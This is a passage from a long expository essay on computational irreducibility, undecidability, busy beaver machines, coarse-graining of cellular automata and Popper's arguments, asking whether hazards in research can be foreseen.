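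No one has shown that anything meets the definition. Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, lists rule 110 and several other candidates, but says that proving the existence of even one irreducible function is an open problem. I1, the premise that some processes are computationally irreducible, is therefore a conjecture if "irreducible" has its formal meaning. Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011), in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, ask whether Wolfram means that no shortcut exists or only that nobody knows one. They lean towards the second reading, under which a process stops being irreducible once someone finds a shortcut.

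### What the time hierarchy theorem proves

Results about speed alone are easier to prove. According to the *time hierarchy theorem*, programs given somewhat more time can solve problems that no program can solve with less. For example, some problems can be solved in about n² log² n steps for an input of length n, but not in about n² steps.

The proof gives CONTRARY, the program from the halting problem, a time limit. The new program takes the text of a program P and runs P on that text for a limited number of steps. If P answers "yes" in time, it outputs "no", and in every other case it outputs "yes". Because of the limit it always stops, so the question it answers is decidable. But any program that always finishes within the limit gives a different answer from it on at least one input, namely its own text. Therefore no program that fast can do the same job. (The full proof takes some care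 over constant factors.)

Zwirn and Delahaye use the theorem to show that nobody can speed up a universal machine by much. A good universal machine can simulate t steps of another machine in about t log t steps. A much faster version would therefore speed up every program it simulated, including those that, by the theorem, nobody can speed up. The speedup can be at most a factor of about log² n, which is roughly 400 when n is a million.

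This is the best-established result in favour of Wolfram's claim, since it shows that no general method of prediction can get far ahead of every program. However, it only covers the worst case. A universal machine simulating the machine that prints 010101 is very easy to predict. The program with the time limit has no shortcut that works across all its inputs, but somebody designed it that way. Rule 30 starting from a single black cell is one rule with one starting row, so the theorem does not show whether it has a shortcut.

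### Whether rule 110 is irreducible

Israeli and Goldenfeld call rule 110 the only elementary automaton proven to be irreducible. Zwirn and Delahaye, writing seven years later, list it only as a candidate. They differ because Israeli and Goldenfeld infer irreducibility from Cook's proof that the rule is universal, while Zwirn and Delahaye require a proof that meets their definition of irreducibility.

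Their caution is justified, because the inference has two gaps. The first is that universality implies nothing about what rule 110 does from a single black cell, the start that Zwirn and Delahaye consider. It means only that some elaborate starting rows make the rule carry out a given computation. Wolfram makes the same point in his announcement of the prizes, and adds that universality doesn't show how long a particular result takes to compute.

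The second gap concerns time, because a universal automaton can be very inefficient. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) describes automata that take n² steps to carry out n steps of a Turing machine. Running the Turing machine itself for a thousand steps therefore shows where the computation will be after a million steps of the automaton. *The Mirage of Universality in Cellular Automata* (2021) likewise describes automata that can perform any computation but, on a standard assumption, cannot do so efficiently.

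Turlough Neary and Damien Woods partly closed the second gap for rule 110 by proving that predicting it is *P-complete*. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by some power of the input's length, n. Predicting n steps of an automaton from a starting row of n cells is in P, because simulation takes about n² updates. Some problems in P, which form a class called NC, can be solved much faster with very many processors, in time bounded by a power of log n. If any P-complete problem were in NC, every problem in P would be. *Majority-Vote Cellular Automata, Ising Dynamics, and P-Completeness* describes P-complete problems as the ones most likely to be inherently sequential.

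So unless P and NC are the same class, which few computer scientists believe, extra processors cannot make predicting rule 110 dramatically faster for every starting row, though smaller speedups remain possible. *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* studies simple models of fluids and shows, on a similar assumption, that the parallel time needed to predict t steps cannot grow more slowly than the square root of t. That limit would still allow predicting a million steps in about the time of a thousand.

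*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) still relies on the stronger reading. It infers from rule 110's universality that computing a cell in row N requires simulating every step in sequence, "without shortcuts". Taken literally, this is false, because the look-up table that covers eight steps per entry is a shortcut. Rule 110 has been proved universal, and predicting it has been proved P-complete. Its irreducibility, from one black cell or from most starting rows, is a conjecture. For rule 30, even universality is a conjecture.

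### Slow to predict but decidable

An irreducible process can still be decidable. Irreducibility and undecidability are easy to confuse, partly because people mention rule 110 in connection with both. Running rule 30 is certain to give the correct colour of the billionth cell in its centre column, and Wolfram has published the first billion cells. If there is no shortcut, finding a cell's colour takes a lot of computation, and more for later cells, but it is always possible.

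A process can also be undecidable in the long run even though each of its steps is reducible. One example is the automaton that needs n² steps to simulate n steps of a universal Turing machine. Each of its states can be computed by a shortcut, but no procedure can tell, for every starting row that encodes a program, whether the program will ever stop.

If irreducibility is the only difficulty, running the process for the period in question can show either that it is safe or that it is dangerous. In this respect, irreducibility gives a better reason to learn by doing than undecidability does.

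But irreducibility puts a minimum on the number of steps, not on the time they take. As Zwirn and Delahaye remark, a modern computer runs a given program faster than an old one. If a metal corrodes over ten years by known rules, a computer may be able to run the same steps in an afternoon, even if none can be skipped.

### What Wolfram infers for science and software

In *Can AI Solve Science?* Wolfram argues that nobody will ever finish science, with or without AI. He treats every natural process as a computation, and supports this assumption with his own project to derive physics from simple rules. Scientists and their AI systems also have to compute to make predictions, and by the Principle of Computational Equivalence their computations are no more sophisticated than nature's. He writes that they would have to be "infinitely smarter" than the system they study to always predict its outcome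 without working through its steps.

Wolfram explains the success of science by saying that every irreducible process contains infinitely many *pockets of reducibility*, and that scientists have mostly worked inside them. Simple examples show that pockets exist. Row n of rule 30 always stretches from a black cell n places to the left of the start to another n places to the right, so we can predict where any row begins and ends with almost no computation. The stripes on the left of the pattern are a larger pocket. Israeli and Goldenfeld found other pockets by grouping cells together and ignoring detail. Wolfram thinks, though, that we often can't avoid questions about nature that lie outside the pockets.

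In *Towards a Theory of Bugs* (2026), Wolfram makes a similar argument about software faults, where the surprises are closer to being hazards. He looks at tiny Turing machines that seem to add 1 to any number. One with three states is correct for every input up to 6 but turns 7 into 9. Another, with four states, is correct up to 62 but turns 63 into 72. A third gives sensible outputs until it receives 42, when it uses more and more tape and never stops. He traces such faults to irreducibility. He writes that people cannot know for sure what a program will do with a particular input unless they have already run it on that input.

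One of Wolfram's own examples, a three-colour automaton meant to turn a block of n cells into a block of 2n, shows that this is too strong. He knows that it always settles and doubles its input, even for values of n that nobody has run. Its patterns look irregular, and the time it takes to settle varies unpredictably around 9n steps, so a fault at some large n might seem quite possible. He can rule one out because the right-hand edge of the pattern either stays still or moves inwards, so the pattern can never spread. The edge could stop moving for good only if the pattern inside it died out, and the rule governing the inside doesn't allow that.

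He also argues that a program whose behaviour people could completely foresee would not be worth running. That is probably true, but safety seldom requires complete foresight. Someone sorting a million names doesn't know which name will end up in position 5,000, but may still have a proof that the list will be in order and that the program will not delete any files. This is a problem for I3, the premise that in some research the existence of a hazard depends on details that only the full run supplies. Showing that the whole process is irreducible does not establish that premise for any particular hazard.

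Wolfram accepts that the property people care about may lie in a pocket of reducibility, and he sees proofs as a way to use such pockets. He found the argument about the doubling automaton by looking at pictures of small runs, and he thinks it would have been immeasurably harder to find from the rule alone. Small runs can therefore reveal why a process will be safe however long it runs. But the small runs of the machine that fails at 63 look just as reassuring, and Wolfram holds that a fault can be arbitrarily rare among a program's inputs.

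## How often programs resist prediction

Every test for halting fails on some program, but people may never come across the programs on which a good test fails. The proofs concern the *worst case*, the hardest instance of a problem. This can be very different from the *typical case*, which is what holds for most instances drawn from a stated population. Mathematicians have proved theorems about the share of all programs that are easy to predict, and a largely amateur group has gone through every small Turing machine one by one.

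### Almost all programs, on one kind of machine

Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, proved that a quick test settles the halting problem for almost all programs on one common type of Turing machine. Here "almost all" means that the share of n-state programs the test settles approaches 100% as n grows.

The tape of these machines has a left end, where the head starts. If the head tries to move left from there, it falls off and the computation ends, but this does not count as halting. The test runs the program for at most n steps and checks whether the program halts or the head falls off before any state repeats. If either happens, this shows whether the program halts.

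This nearly always happens because a randomly chosen program with a huge number of states will almost certainly enter a new state at each of its first few hundred steps. The instruction for a new state is equally likely to move the head left or right, whatever has happened so far, so the head follows a random walk. The mathematician George Pólya proved that such a walk eventually falls off the end with probability 1. Half of all programs fall off at the first step and another eighth at the third.

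So almost all of these programs are predictable because almost all of them crash. Hamkins and Miasnikov call this behaviour typical and trivial. The share of programs the test covers also grows slowly with the number of states. By the same random-walk reasoning, the test misses about 8% of programs with 10,000 states, and misses fewer than 1% only once programs have tens of millions of states.

The proof fails if the tape is endless in both directions, because there is then no end to fall off. Hamkins and Miasnikov admit that this is unsatisfactory. They can still decide whether a program halts for about 13.5% of programs on such machines. These programs never halt because they have no instruction that leads to the halt state. Each of a program's 2n instructions avoids that state with probability n/(n + 1), and the chance that all of them do approaches 1/e² as n grows. They left open whether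 any test can decide halting for a majority of programs on these machines.

### The choice of programming language

The choice of programming language does not affect whether the halting problem is decidable, but it does affect the share of programs for which it is easy to tell whether they halt. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, point out that one could design a universal language in which most programs stop or hang for trivial reasons. Hamkins and Miasnikov give the example of C++, where almost every program does nothing if files with syntax errors count as programs that do nothing.

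To exclude such tricks, Bienvenu and colleagues study *optimal* languages, which can express anything another language can with at most a fixed number of extra bits. In the simplest kind, each program is a code for another language followed by a program in that language. If a language's code is 20 bits long, about one in a million programs of any given length uses that language.

In a language like this, no test can approach 100% accuracy. Given any test that always answers, someone can design a language, SPITE, in which a program's behaviour depends only on its length. SPITE applies the test to every program of that length that begins with SPITE's own code. If the test outputs "halts" for most of these programs, they all loop forever; otherwise, they all halt. The test is therefore wrong on at least half of SPITE's programs at every length. This is the trick from the halting proof, applied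 to a fixed share of all programs instead of a single one.

A fixed share can still be tiny. With a 20-bit code, SPITE guarantees an error rate of only about one in two million, which most funders would accept. Bienvenu and colleagues also prove that, for these languages, the fraction of programs that halt never approaches a limit as the permitted length increases, so there is no long-run percentage of programs that halt.

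### Programs that have already run for a long time

In *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, Calude and Stay show how to compute a cutoff time for programs of a given length. A program still running at that time has less than a 1 in 2^k chance of ever halting, where k is any whole number chosen in advance. With k = 20, the chance is less than one in a million.

They assume that running times follow a probability distribution that a computer can calculate. Under any such distribution very long times are rare, and a computer can find a T beyond which less than 1/2^k of the probability remains. The result is therefore close to a restatement of the assumption. For their example distribution, T is only k plus a constant, so every extra step of waiting halves the chance that the program will halt.

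Calude and Stay defend the assumption by showing that most long times are impossible stopping times for a short program. A short program that stops after an enormous number of steps is itself a short description of that number, and few large numbers have short descriptions. This shows that late stopping times are rare, but not that few programs stop at them, because programs do not stop at times picked at random.

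In an optimal language, T cannot in general bound the actual share of programs that halt later. If it could, we could let k grow with program length, run each program until T, and guess that any still running will never halt. The error rate would then shrink towards zero, which SPITE rules out.

### Every five-state machine

The Busy Beaver Challenge, the collaboration that settled the last five-state machines in 2024, covered a whole population of machines, so it did not need to assume a distribution. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports that there are 16,679,880,978,201 five-state machines with two symbols. Many are copies of one another with the states renamed, or differ only in instructions they never reach, which leaves 181,385,789 to examine. The proof establishes whether each of these halts when it starts on a blank tape.

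The hard part was proving that the other machines never halt. Most of the methods involve finding a set of configurations (a configuration is the tape's contents together with the head's position and state) that includes the starting one, contains no halting one, and is closed, meaning that a step from any configuration in the set leads to another in the set. Such a set can be far simpler than the machine's history, so it's possible to prove that a machine never halts without working out which configurations it will pass through.

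After simple loops were excluded, one family of methods settled slightly more than 99.87% of the remaining machines. Only 13 machines in the whole population needed individual proofs. One of these, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps before it begins to repeat. A computer running a billion steps a second would take about 10^35 years to reach the repetition.

Experts had expected much less. Tibor Radó, who invented the busy beaver problem, wrote in 1963 that the situation for four states seemed "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady published a solution for four states in 1983, and in 1990 predicted that nobody would ever prove the five-state values.

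Since the old record of 47,176,870 steps is the maximum, anyone can now tell whether a five-state machine halts by running it for that long. But nobody could be certain that this limit was long enough until people had determined whether each five-state machine halts.

### Six states and Antihydra

The next size, six states, is much harder. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of six-state machines at 2.32 × 10^17. The table shows what is known about each size as of late 2026. It combines the proved values in Blanchard and colleagues with later records and counts from BusyBeaverWiki, a site run by people who work on these machines.

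| States | Longest known run that ends, in steps | Unsettled machines |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 21 | 0 |
| 4 | 107 | 0 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 | 0 |
| 6 | more than a tower of 11 million tens | 608 |
| 7 | at least as long as for six states | 15,743,264 |

A tower of three tens is 10^(10^10), or 1 followed by ten billion zeros. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) explains that nobody could physically write out the six-state record in standard notation. Researchers found rules that skip over almost all of the record machine's steps, which is how they know it halts. If it did something terrible when it halted, people could in practice learn of it only by reasoning about the machine.

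In the count of 608, from 30 October 2026, two machines count as one if settling one would settle the other. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, there are 1,303 if each machine is counted separately. Even if each of these stands for 100,000 near-copies, they make up less than one in a billion of all six-state machines. The list had 1,458,704 entries in May 2023 and 1,618 by October 2025.

Some of the remaining machines may stay undecided for a long time. The best known is *Antihydra*, which a contributor called mxdys picked out in June 2024. Its behaviour amounts to a simple calculation that starts with the number 8 and a counter at 0. At each step, the counter goes up by 2 if the number is even and down by 1 if it is odd, and then the number increases by half of itself, rounded down. The numbers begin 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60. Antihydra halts if the counter ever reaches −1, which would mean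 that odd numbers had come up more than twice as often as even ones.

Nobody knows how to prove that this never happens. The game resembles the famously hard Collatz problem of whether every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. The game is also closely related to an old question from Kurt Mahler about the powers of 3/2.

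Almost everyone who has looked at Antihydra nevertheless expects it to run forever. If odd and even numbers come up like heads and tails, the counter rises by half a point per round on average. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* reports a simulation of 2^38 rounds, about 275 billion, after which the counter stood above 137 billion. On the coin-toss assumption, the chance that it ever falls back to −1 is smaller than 1 divided by a number with 28 billion digits, which would be good enough for a funding decision. Antihydra is easy to predict if the coin-toss assumption is sound, and the proof still missing is largely a matter of justifying that assumption.

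The same kind of estimate gives a confident answer for every other recognised six-state machine of this type except one, which seems to have a three-in-five chance of ending up in a repeating pattern and a two-in-five chance of halting. As of late November 2026, BusyBeaverWiki listed no solution for Antihydra or any of the others. Dos Santos and colleagues, who work mainly at Google DeepMind, have meanwhile added 11 previously unanalysed six-state machines to the list. Their AI system proved that each machine halts if and only if a particular Collatz-like process reaches a certain point. It is still unknown whether any of those processes does.

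These machines show that hard cases need not be contrived, which weakens a reassuring reply to the undecidability proofs. Programmers can build hard cases, such as the search for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, which Blanchard and colleagues note fits into a 25-state machine. But nobody designed Antihydra, and BusyBeaverWiki notes that the smallest known machines of this kind were all discovered "in the wild", by people going through lists of machines.

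The pattern also appears outside Turing machines, in Fractran, a language whose programs are lists of fractions. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) reports that researchers using Claude Opus 4.6 provisionally settled all Fractran programs of size 21 in March 2026. That month they also found a program of size 22 whose halting depends on a hard mathematical problem.

Larger random programs are still mostly easy to predict. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, sampled 2.2 million programs of up to 24 instructions and found that 1.6% performed a forbidden operation. Running each program for 128 steps was enough to identify all of those that did.

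### Research directions are not random programs

None of these populations resembles the set of projects that scientists propose. A random program has no purpose, and most random programs either do something dull within a few steps or get stuck in a simple pattern. Scientists filter out the dull cases before they apply for grants, since a project whose result everybody can foresee is unlikely to win funding. They also choose research directions partly because nobody has explored them.

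The list of 608 unsettled machines may therefore be a closer comparison than the 2.32 × 10^17 machines it came from. It contains the machines left after people removed all those they knew how to predict. Hard cases can be extremely rare among all programs and still common on such a list.

However, a direction can be unexplored without being hard to predict. The list shrank by almost half in six months, to 1,104 machines in April 2026. Many of the machines had been on it only because nobody had yet tried the right method. Likewise, a laboratory may simply not have got round to measuring its metal mixtures, and a chemist might guess most of their properties correctly.

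## Experiments on approximate prediction

Nobody has a shortcut to the complete later states of an irreducible process, but people usually want to know much less. In 2004 the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld tested how much easier prediction becomes when detail is left out. They observed that pessimism about irreducible systems "assumes that infinite precision is required", while physicists mostly want large-scale or statistical information. In 2006 they extended the experiments and tried to explain the results in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*.

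### Grouping cells and merging states

*Coarse-graining* means replacing a detailed description by a simpler one that groups parts together and drops detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld applied it to the 256 elementary cellular automata as follows:

1. They cut the row into blocks of N cells. A block of three cells, for example, has 2^3 = 8 possible states.
2. They ran the automaton for N steps from every possible setting of three neighbouring blocks and recorded what the middle block became. Three blocks are enough because no influence travels more than N cells in N steps.
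3. They merged the block states into fewer colours, for instance by calling one state black and the other seven white.
4. They checked whether the merged colours follow a rule of their own.

Step 4 checks that whenever two settings of three neighbouring blocks look the same after merging, the middle blocks they lead to also look the same after merging. If this fails even once, the present coarse colours do not determine the next ones, and that way of merging can't be used. In symbols, the condition is P(A(x)) = B(P(x)) for every starting row x, where A is N steps of the original automaton, B is one step of the coarse rule and P is the merging.

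When the condition holds, merging the starting row and running the coarse rule for t steps gives the same result as running the original rule for N × t steps and merging at the end. The forecast is therefore exact, but it leaves out the detail that merging removes.

One example is Rule 184, a toy model of a one-lane road. Black cells are cars, and a car moves one place to the right whenever that place is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in pairs and coloured each pair by whether it held no cars, one car or two. The three colours follow their own rule, so running that rule predicts where traffic jams will be without tracking individual cars.

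### Results for the 256 rules

Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules, including some from each of Wolfram's four classes. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, their mirror images, and the versions that swap black and white. Most of these look random, but rule 154 belongs to the class with repeating or nested patterns, so the method can fail even on rules whose patterns look simple.

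The failures may only mean that nobody has searched far enough. There are 14 useful ways to merge the states of a two-cell block into two colours, 65,534 for a four-cell block and about 3.4 × 10^38 for a seven-cell block. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, searched all of these by abandoning each partial merging as soon as it broke the condition. They found 56 new coarse-grainings from one elementary rule to another, but none for the 16 resistant rules. They left open whether those rules have any coarse-graining.

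Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that they ran out of computing power. The table that describes how blocks behave becomes enormous as the blocks grow, but the original rule's eight entries determine all of it, so it must contain many regularities that merging can exploit. With two-cell blocks, about a third of the elementary rules already had a two-colour coarse-graining, compared with one in 16 million randomly chosen four-colour automata. Magiera and Dzwinel (2014), in *A Novel Algorithm for Coarse-Graining of Cellular Automata*, also found that the share of elementary rules with a coarse-graining rises strongly with block size.

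But the figure of 240 makes prediction sound easier than it is, because some valid coarse-grainings contain almost no information.

### Why rule 110 reduces to almost nothing

Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained rule 110, which is universal, to rule 0, which turns every cell white at the first step. They grouped the cells into blocks of five and counted a block as black if its cells were 01010 (where 1 is black) and as white otherwise.

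This works because rule 110 never produces 01010. The pattern 010 can arise only from the five cells 11100 in the row above. Since 01010 contains 010 twice, two places apart, the row above would have to contain two copies of 11100, also two places apart. This is impossible because the copies would require different values in some of the cells they share. The pattern 01010 can therefore appear only in the starting row, and every coarse cell is white from then on.

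The forecast is correct forever, but it rules out only one pattern. Israeli and Goldenfeld call the result trivial. They also found coarse-grainings of rule 110 that keep nearly all the detail, such as one that merges the 64 states of a six-cell block into 63. However, these are about as complicated as rule 110 itself.

In *Investigating Emergence by Coarse Graining Elementary Cellular Automata*, Weeks, Polack and Stepney use mutual information to measure how much information a coarse row gives about the detailed one. A coarse row that is always white gives none. They conclude that finding a valid coarse-graining is much easier than finding a good one.

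Israeli and Goldenfeld had more success with a universal automaton of 14 colours designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik. It has a four-colour coarse-graining in which every coarse cell keeps its colour, and the colours mark three kinds of lasting structure. Anyone who knows where these structures are at the start therefore knows where they will always be. Albert and Culik had left parts of the rule unspecified, and the result is partly due to Israeli and Goldenfeld's choice to fill those gaps by leaving cells unchanged.

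### Rule 146 and an alarm that can be predicted

Rule 146 gives a more useful example. A black cell stays black only if both its neighbours are black, and a white cell turns black only if exactly one of its neighbours is black. The resulting pattern looks random. Suppose three adjacent black cells are dangerous and set off an alarm.

Three adjacent cells can all be black only if they and the cells on either side of them, five in all, were black one step earlier. If the middle cell was black before, it stayed black only because both its neighbours were black, and they stayed black only because their outer neighbours were black too. If the middle cell was white before, it turned black only because exactly one of its neighbours was black. But that neighbour was next to a white cell, so it would have turned white, and the three cells could not all be black now.

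So no new run of three or more black cells can form, and existing runs lose one cell at each end at every step. We can group the cells into blocks of three and call a block black only if all its cells are black. After three steps, a block is black only if it and both neighbouring blocks were black at the start. The blocks therefore follow rule 128, one of the simplest rules. The table shows what happens to a run of 30 black cells that lines up with the blocks and is surrounded by white cells.

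| Coarse steps | Steps of rule 146 | Black coarse cells | Cells left in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 | 3 | 8 | 24 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 3 | 9 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The run disappears after 5 coarse steps, or 15 steps of the original, and the alarm can never go off again. Finding this out doesn't require simulating even the coarse rule, because a run of 10 coarse cells that loses two per step lasts five steps. Establishing the coarse rule takes only 512 short trials, one for each setting of nine cells, and the rule then holds for rows of any length and any number of steps.

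Everything else about the pattern may remain hard to predict. Israeli and Goldenfeld replaced one three-cell block in a starting row with a different block of the same coarse colour. The differences between the two runs spread without limit, but the coarse pictures stayed identical. A process can therefore be extremely sensitive to small changes that have no effect on the danger it poses.

A run of three black cells that straddles two blocks sets off the alarm but leaves both blocks white, so the coarse picture doesn't show it. Only runs of three or four cells can be missed this way, and they disappear at the next step. If a single step is long enough to do damage, a reviewer would have to repeat the check with the blocks shifted by one cell and then by two.

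Weeks and colleagues criticise coarse-grainings like this one because they describe the early behaviour and then produce only blank rows. That is a fair complaint if the goal is to understand the pattern, but for someone worried about the alarm, a blank row is the best possible forecast. Even the coarse-graining of rule 110 to rule 0 would be valuable if 01010 were the dangerous pattern.

Weeks and colleagues also tried relaxing the condition to let the coarse rule sometimes be wrong, which in some cases gives a better description. For rule 186, the exact coarse-graining with two-cell blocks covers only triangles that soon fade, while a relaxed one follows the lasting diagonal stripes. Such a forecast is approximate in the ordinary sense, so a reviewer could rely on it only after finding out how often it is wrong and whether its errors are false alarms or missed dangers.

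### Tabatabaei Ghomi on standards of precision

In *Setting the Demons Loose*, the philosopher of science Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) argues from results like these that irreducibility rules out only predictions that cover every case, extend into the unlimited future or are perfectly precise.

He reaches this conclusion by considering several precise definitions of irreducibility. If it means that the halting problem applies, particular cases may still be predictable. If it means that no program has a better running time, the comparison is guaranteed to hold only in the long run. He illustrates this with programs that count dividing bacteria. One adds the new bacteria one by one and needs 2^n − 1 additions for n generations. Another is far more efficient in the long run but has so much overhead that it is slower for about the first ten generations. During those generations, the first program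 can predict the second.

Irreducibility might also mean that prediction is *NP-hard*, which roughly means that nobody knows a method that gives exact answers to large cases in a reasonable time. Good approximate answers may still be quick to find. For example, seating wedding guests so that friends share tables and enemies do not is NP-hard, but people still find acceptable seating plans.

Tabatabaei Ghomi then argues that prediction comes in degrees. Weather forecasters measure success with the *Brier score*. They square the difference between the probability given to each outcome and what happened (1 or 0), add up the squares for each forecast, and average the totals over all forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, the best score is 0 and the worst is 2. If two forecasters are each right on six days out of ten, one who always claims 60% confidence scores 0.48, and one who always claims 90%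 confidence scores 0.66. No real forecaster scores 0 for long, because measurements contain noise and small errors grow, so everything in nature would count as unpredictable if predictions had to be perfect.

The risk researcher Sornette (2025), in *Mastering Uncertainty*, makes a similar point about the air in a room. The motion of its molecules is too complicated to work out, but its pressure, volume and temperature obey a simple law. He thinks forecasters should, like doctors, look for signs of trouble, such as a system taking longer to recover from small shocks. He cites his group's warnings before the 2006 peak in American house prices and before falls in the Chinese stock market. He does not say how many of the group's warnings were false alarms, so these successes are weak evidence for the method.

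Tabatabaei Ghomi's argument shows that a process's irreducibility does not by itself imply that nobody can foresee its dangers. Judging danger usually means answering a coarse question. The funder of the metals search, for example, wants to know whether the dust might burn, not which grain would catch fire first.

But he overstates when he claims that irreducibility always disappears under coarse-graining, however one defines it. His example is the reduction of rule 110 to rule 0, which is nearly empty, and 16 elementary rules have no known coarse-graining. His argument shows that a good forecast of an irreducible process may exist, but somebody still has to find one for the danger in question.

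### Whether danger is a coarse or a fine property

A yes-or-no question can still depend on fine details. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* uses the question of whether one particular cell will be black to illustrate how hard rule 110 is to predict. Suppose somebody wires a bomb to one cell of rule 146 so that it explodes if that cell is black at step 1,000. The coarse row will be white whether or not the bomb explodes. The process is the same as before, but this danger depends on details that the coarse-graining removed.

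The scanner paint could be like the bomb. If it works only at one exact ratio of metals, a description such as "mostly copper" covers the dangerous mixture along with thousands of useless ones.

Averages over a whole system are not always predictable either. In *More Really is Different*, Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008) studied an infinite grid of tiny magnets. They chose the forces between neighbours so that the grid's lowest-energy pattern encodes, row by row, the history of a universal cellular automaton. They then added blocks whose magnets all point the same way, with the direction set by the colour of a single cell. These blocks amplify the effect of that cell until it dominates the grid's average magnetisation. No procedure can compute that average for every such grid.

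The problem remains when the coarse-graining is repeated. Watson, Onorati and Cubitt (2021), in *Uncomputably Complex Renormalisation Group Flows*, analysed a model of a quantum material in which each round of grouping is quick to compute. The description always approaches one of two simple forms, but no procedure can determine which one for every version of the material. The descriptions of two nearly identical versions can stay close for a number of rounds that nobody can compute in advance, and then separate abruptly.

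Both results concern infinite systems that physicists designed to be undecidable. They refute the principle that coarse properties are always predictable, but they do not show that the danger of a three-year search through metals is unpredictable even in coarse terms.

Rare outcomes are a more practical worry. Suppose that one project in a thousand contains a serious hazard. A forecaster who declares every project perfectly safe gets a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.002 but misses every hazardous project. A forecaster who gives each project a 0.1% chance of a hazard scores practically the same. Tabatabaei Ghomi says that less than perfect precision is good enough for most of science, but a high average score is poor evidence that anyone can foresee rare disasters.

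A coarse judgement is reliable only if the possibilities can be grouped so that everything in a group is equally safe or equally dangerous. What happens to the groups must also depend only on the groups, not on differences within them, as with the blocks of rule 146, and somebody must be able to discover this from theory or small tests. Burning metal dust probably meets these conditions, because how easily it catches fire depends on things like grain size and the heat the metal gives off, and hardly at all on where each grain lies. The proofs about five-state Turing machines use the same idea to show that a machine's whole future stays within a set of harmless configurations.

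The objection is right about a particular hazard if every computationally feasible grouping puts dangerous and harmless cases together. One failed attempt at grouping is little evidence of this, since larger blocks often worked for rules where small ones had failed. The argument from irreducibility requires only that some hazards be of this kind, and it would be surprising if none were. But a reviewer may still know something useful about such hazards. A physicist who didn't know the recipe for the scanner paint could notice that the laboratory plans to test thousands of thin metal films, and that some of them might block the radiation that scanners use.

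## Philosophical arguments that future knowledge cannot be foreseen

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can foresee the results of research, for a more general reason than undecidability or irreducibility. They argue that a person who could describe tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. If they are right, this applies to a search through alloys as much as to the study of a computer program with complex behaviour, even if the alloys behave simply.

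### Popper's argument against predicting history

Karl Popper directed his argument at *historicism*, his name for theories that claim to find laws of historical development and to foretell from them what must come next. Marxism was one of his targets, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* recounts that he had briefly been a Marxist himself in 1919. The argument appears in the 1957 preface to his book *The Poverty of Historicism*. A blog post, *Can we predict the future course of history?*, sets it out in five steps, which amount to this:

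1. The growth of knowledge has a strong influence on human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of human history.
4. So no scientific theory of historical development can be a basis for predicting history.
5. So historicists are attempting something impossible, and historicism collapses.

Popper thought that this ruled out only social predictions about historical developments that new knowledge might influence. Economists, for example, can still test a theory by predicting what will happen under stated conditions.

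A research funder needs to know whether step 2 is true. Popper's reason for it in the preface is that if knowledge really grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". He found this convincing but accepted that it was not a logical proof. The claim is nearly true by definition. Suppose a chemist correctly works out today that mixture 212 will conduct electricity well. That is then not something people will know *only* tomorrow, so Popper's sentence is still true. It would be true whether chemists could work out the properties of five of the 20,000 mixtures in advance or of all but five.

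The sentence also doesn't distinguish between foreseeing a discovery's content, its kind and its consequences. The table gives examples from the metals search.

| What somebody foresees | Burning dust | Scanner paint |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Which mixture catches fire in damp air, and how finely ground it has to be | The metals, proportions and thickness that hide a suitcase's contents |
| Kind | Some of the mixtures will probably burn as fine dust | Some thin film will probably block the scanner's radiation |
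| Consequence | If the dust burns, a fire in the store room could spread | If such a paint exists, smugglers will want it |

Foreseeing the content of a discovery may amount to making it, but people can foresee what kind of discovery it will be, or its consequences, without making it. A transport ministry can work out how a car battery that charges in one minute would affect the electricity grid without knowing how to build one. Similarly, an amateur playing chess against a grandmaster can predict the result but not the grandmaster's moves, because an amateur who could predict those would play as well as the grandmaster. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) applies the same idea to highly intelligent machines: people might learn to predict the overall outcome with some statistical certainty, but not every step towards it.

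In 2004 the philosopher Eerik Lagerspetz reconstructed Popper's argument and defended it against some of its critics, but he also argued that it is based on a weak form of historicism. This historicism is most likely in step 1, because that step is a general claim about what shapes history and must remain true in the future for the argument to work. This is awkward for Popper, but it doesn't matter to a funder, who needs only step 2.

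### Predicting one's own results

In the preface Popper also mentioned a stricter argument, which he did regard as a proof, that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict all its own future results by scientific methods. He had introduced the idea in two 1950 papers, both called *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics*, and he returned to it in *The Open Universe* (1982). He wanted to refute the doctrine that a predictor inside the universe could, in principle, calculate every future event to any desired precision. Takács explains in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* that Popper derived the impossibility of self-prediction from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

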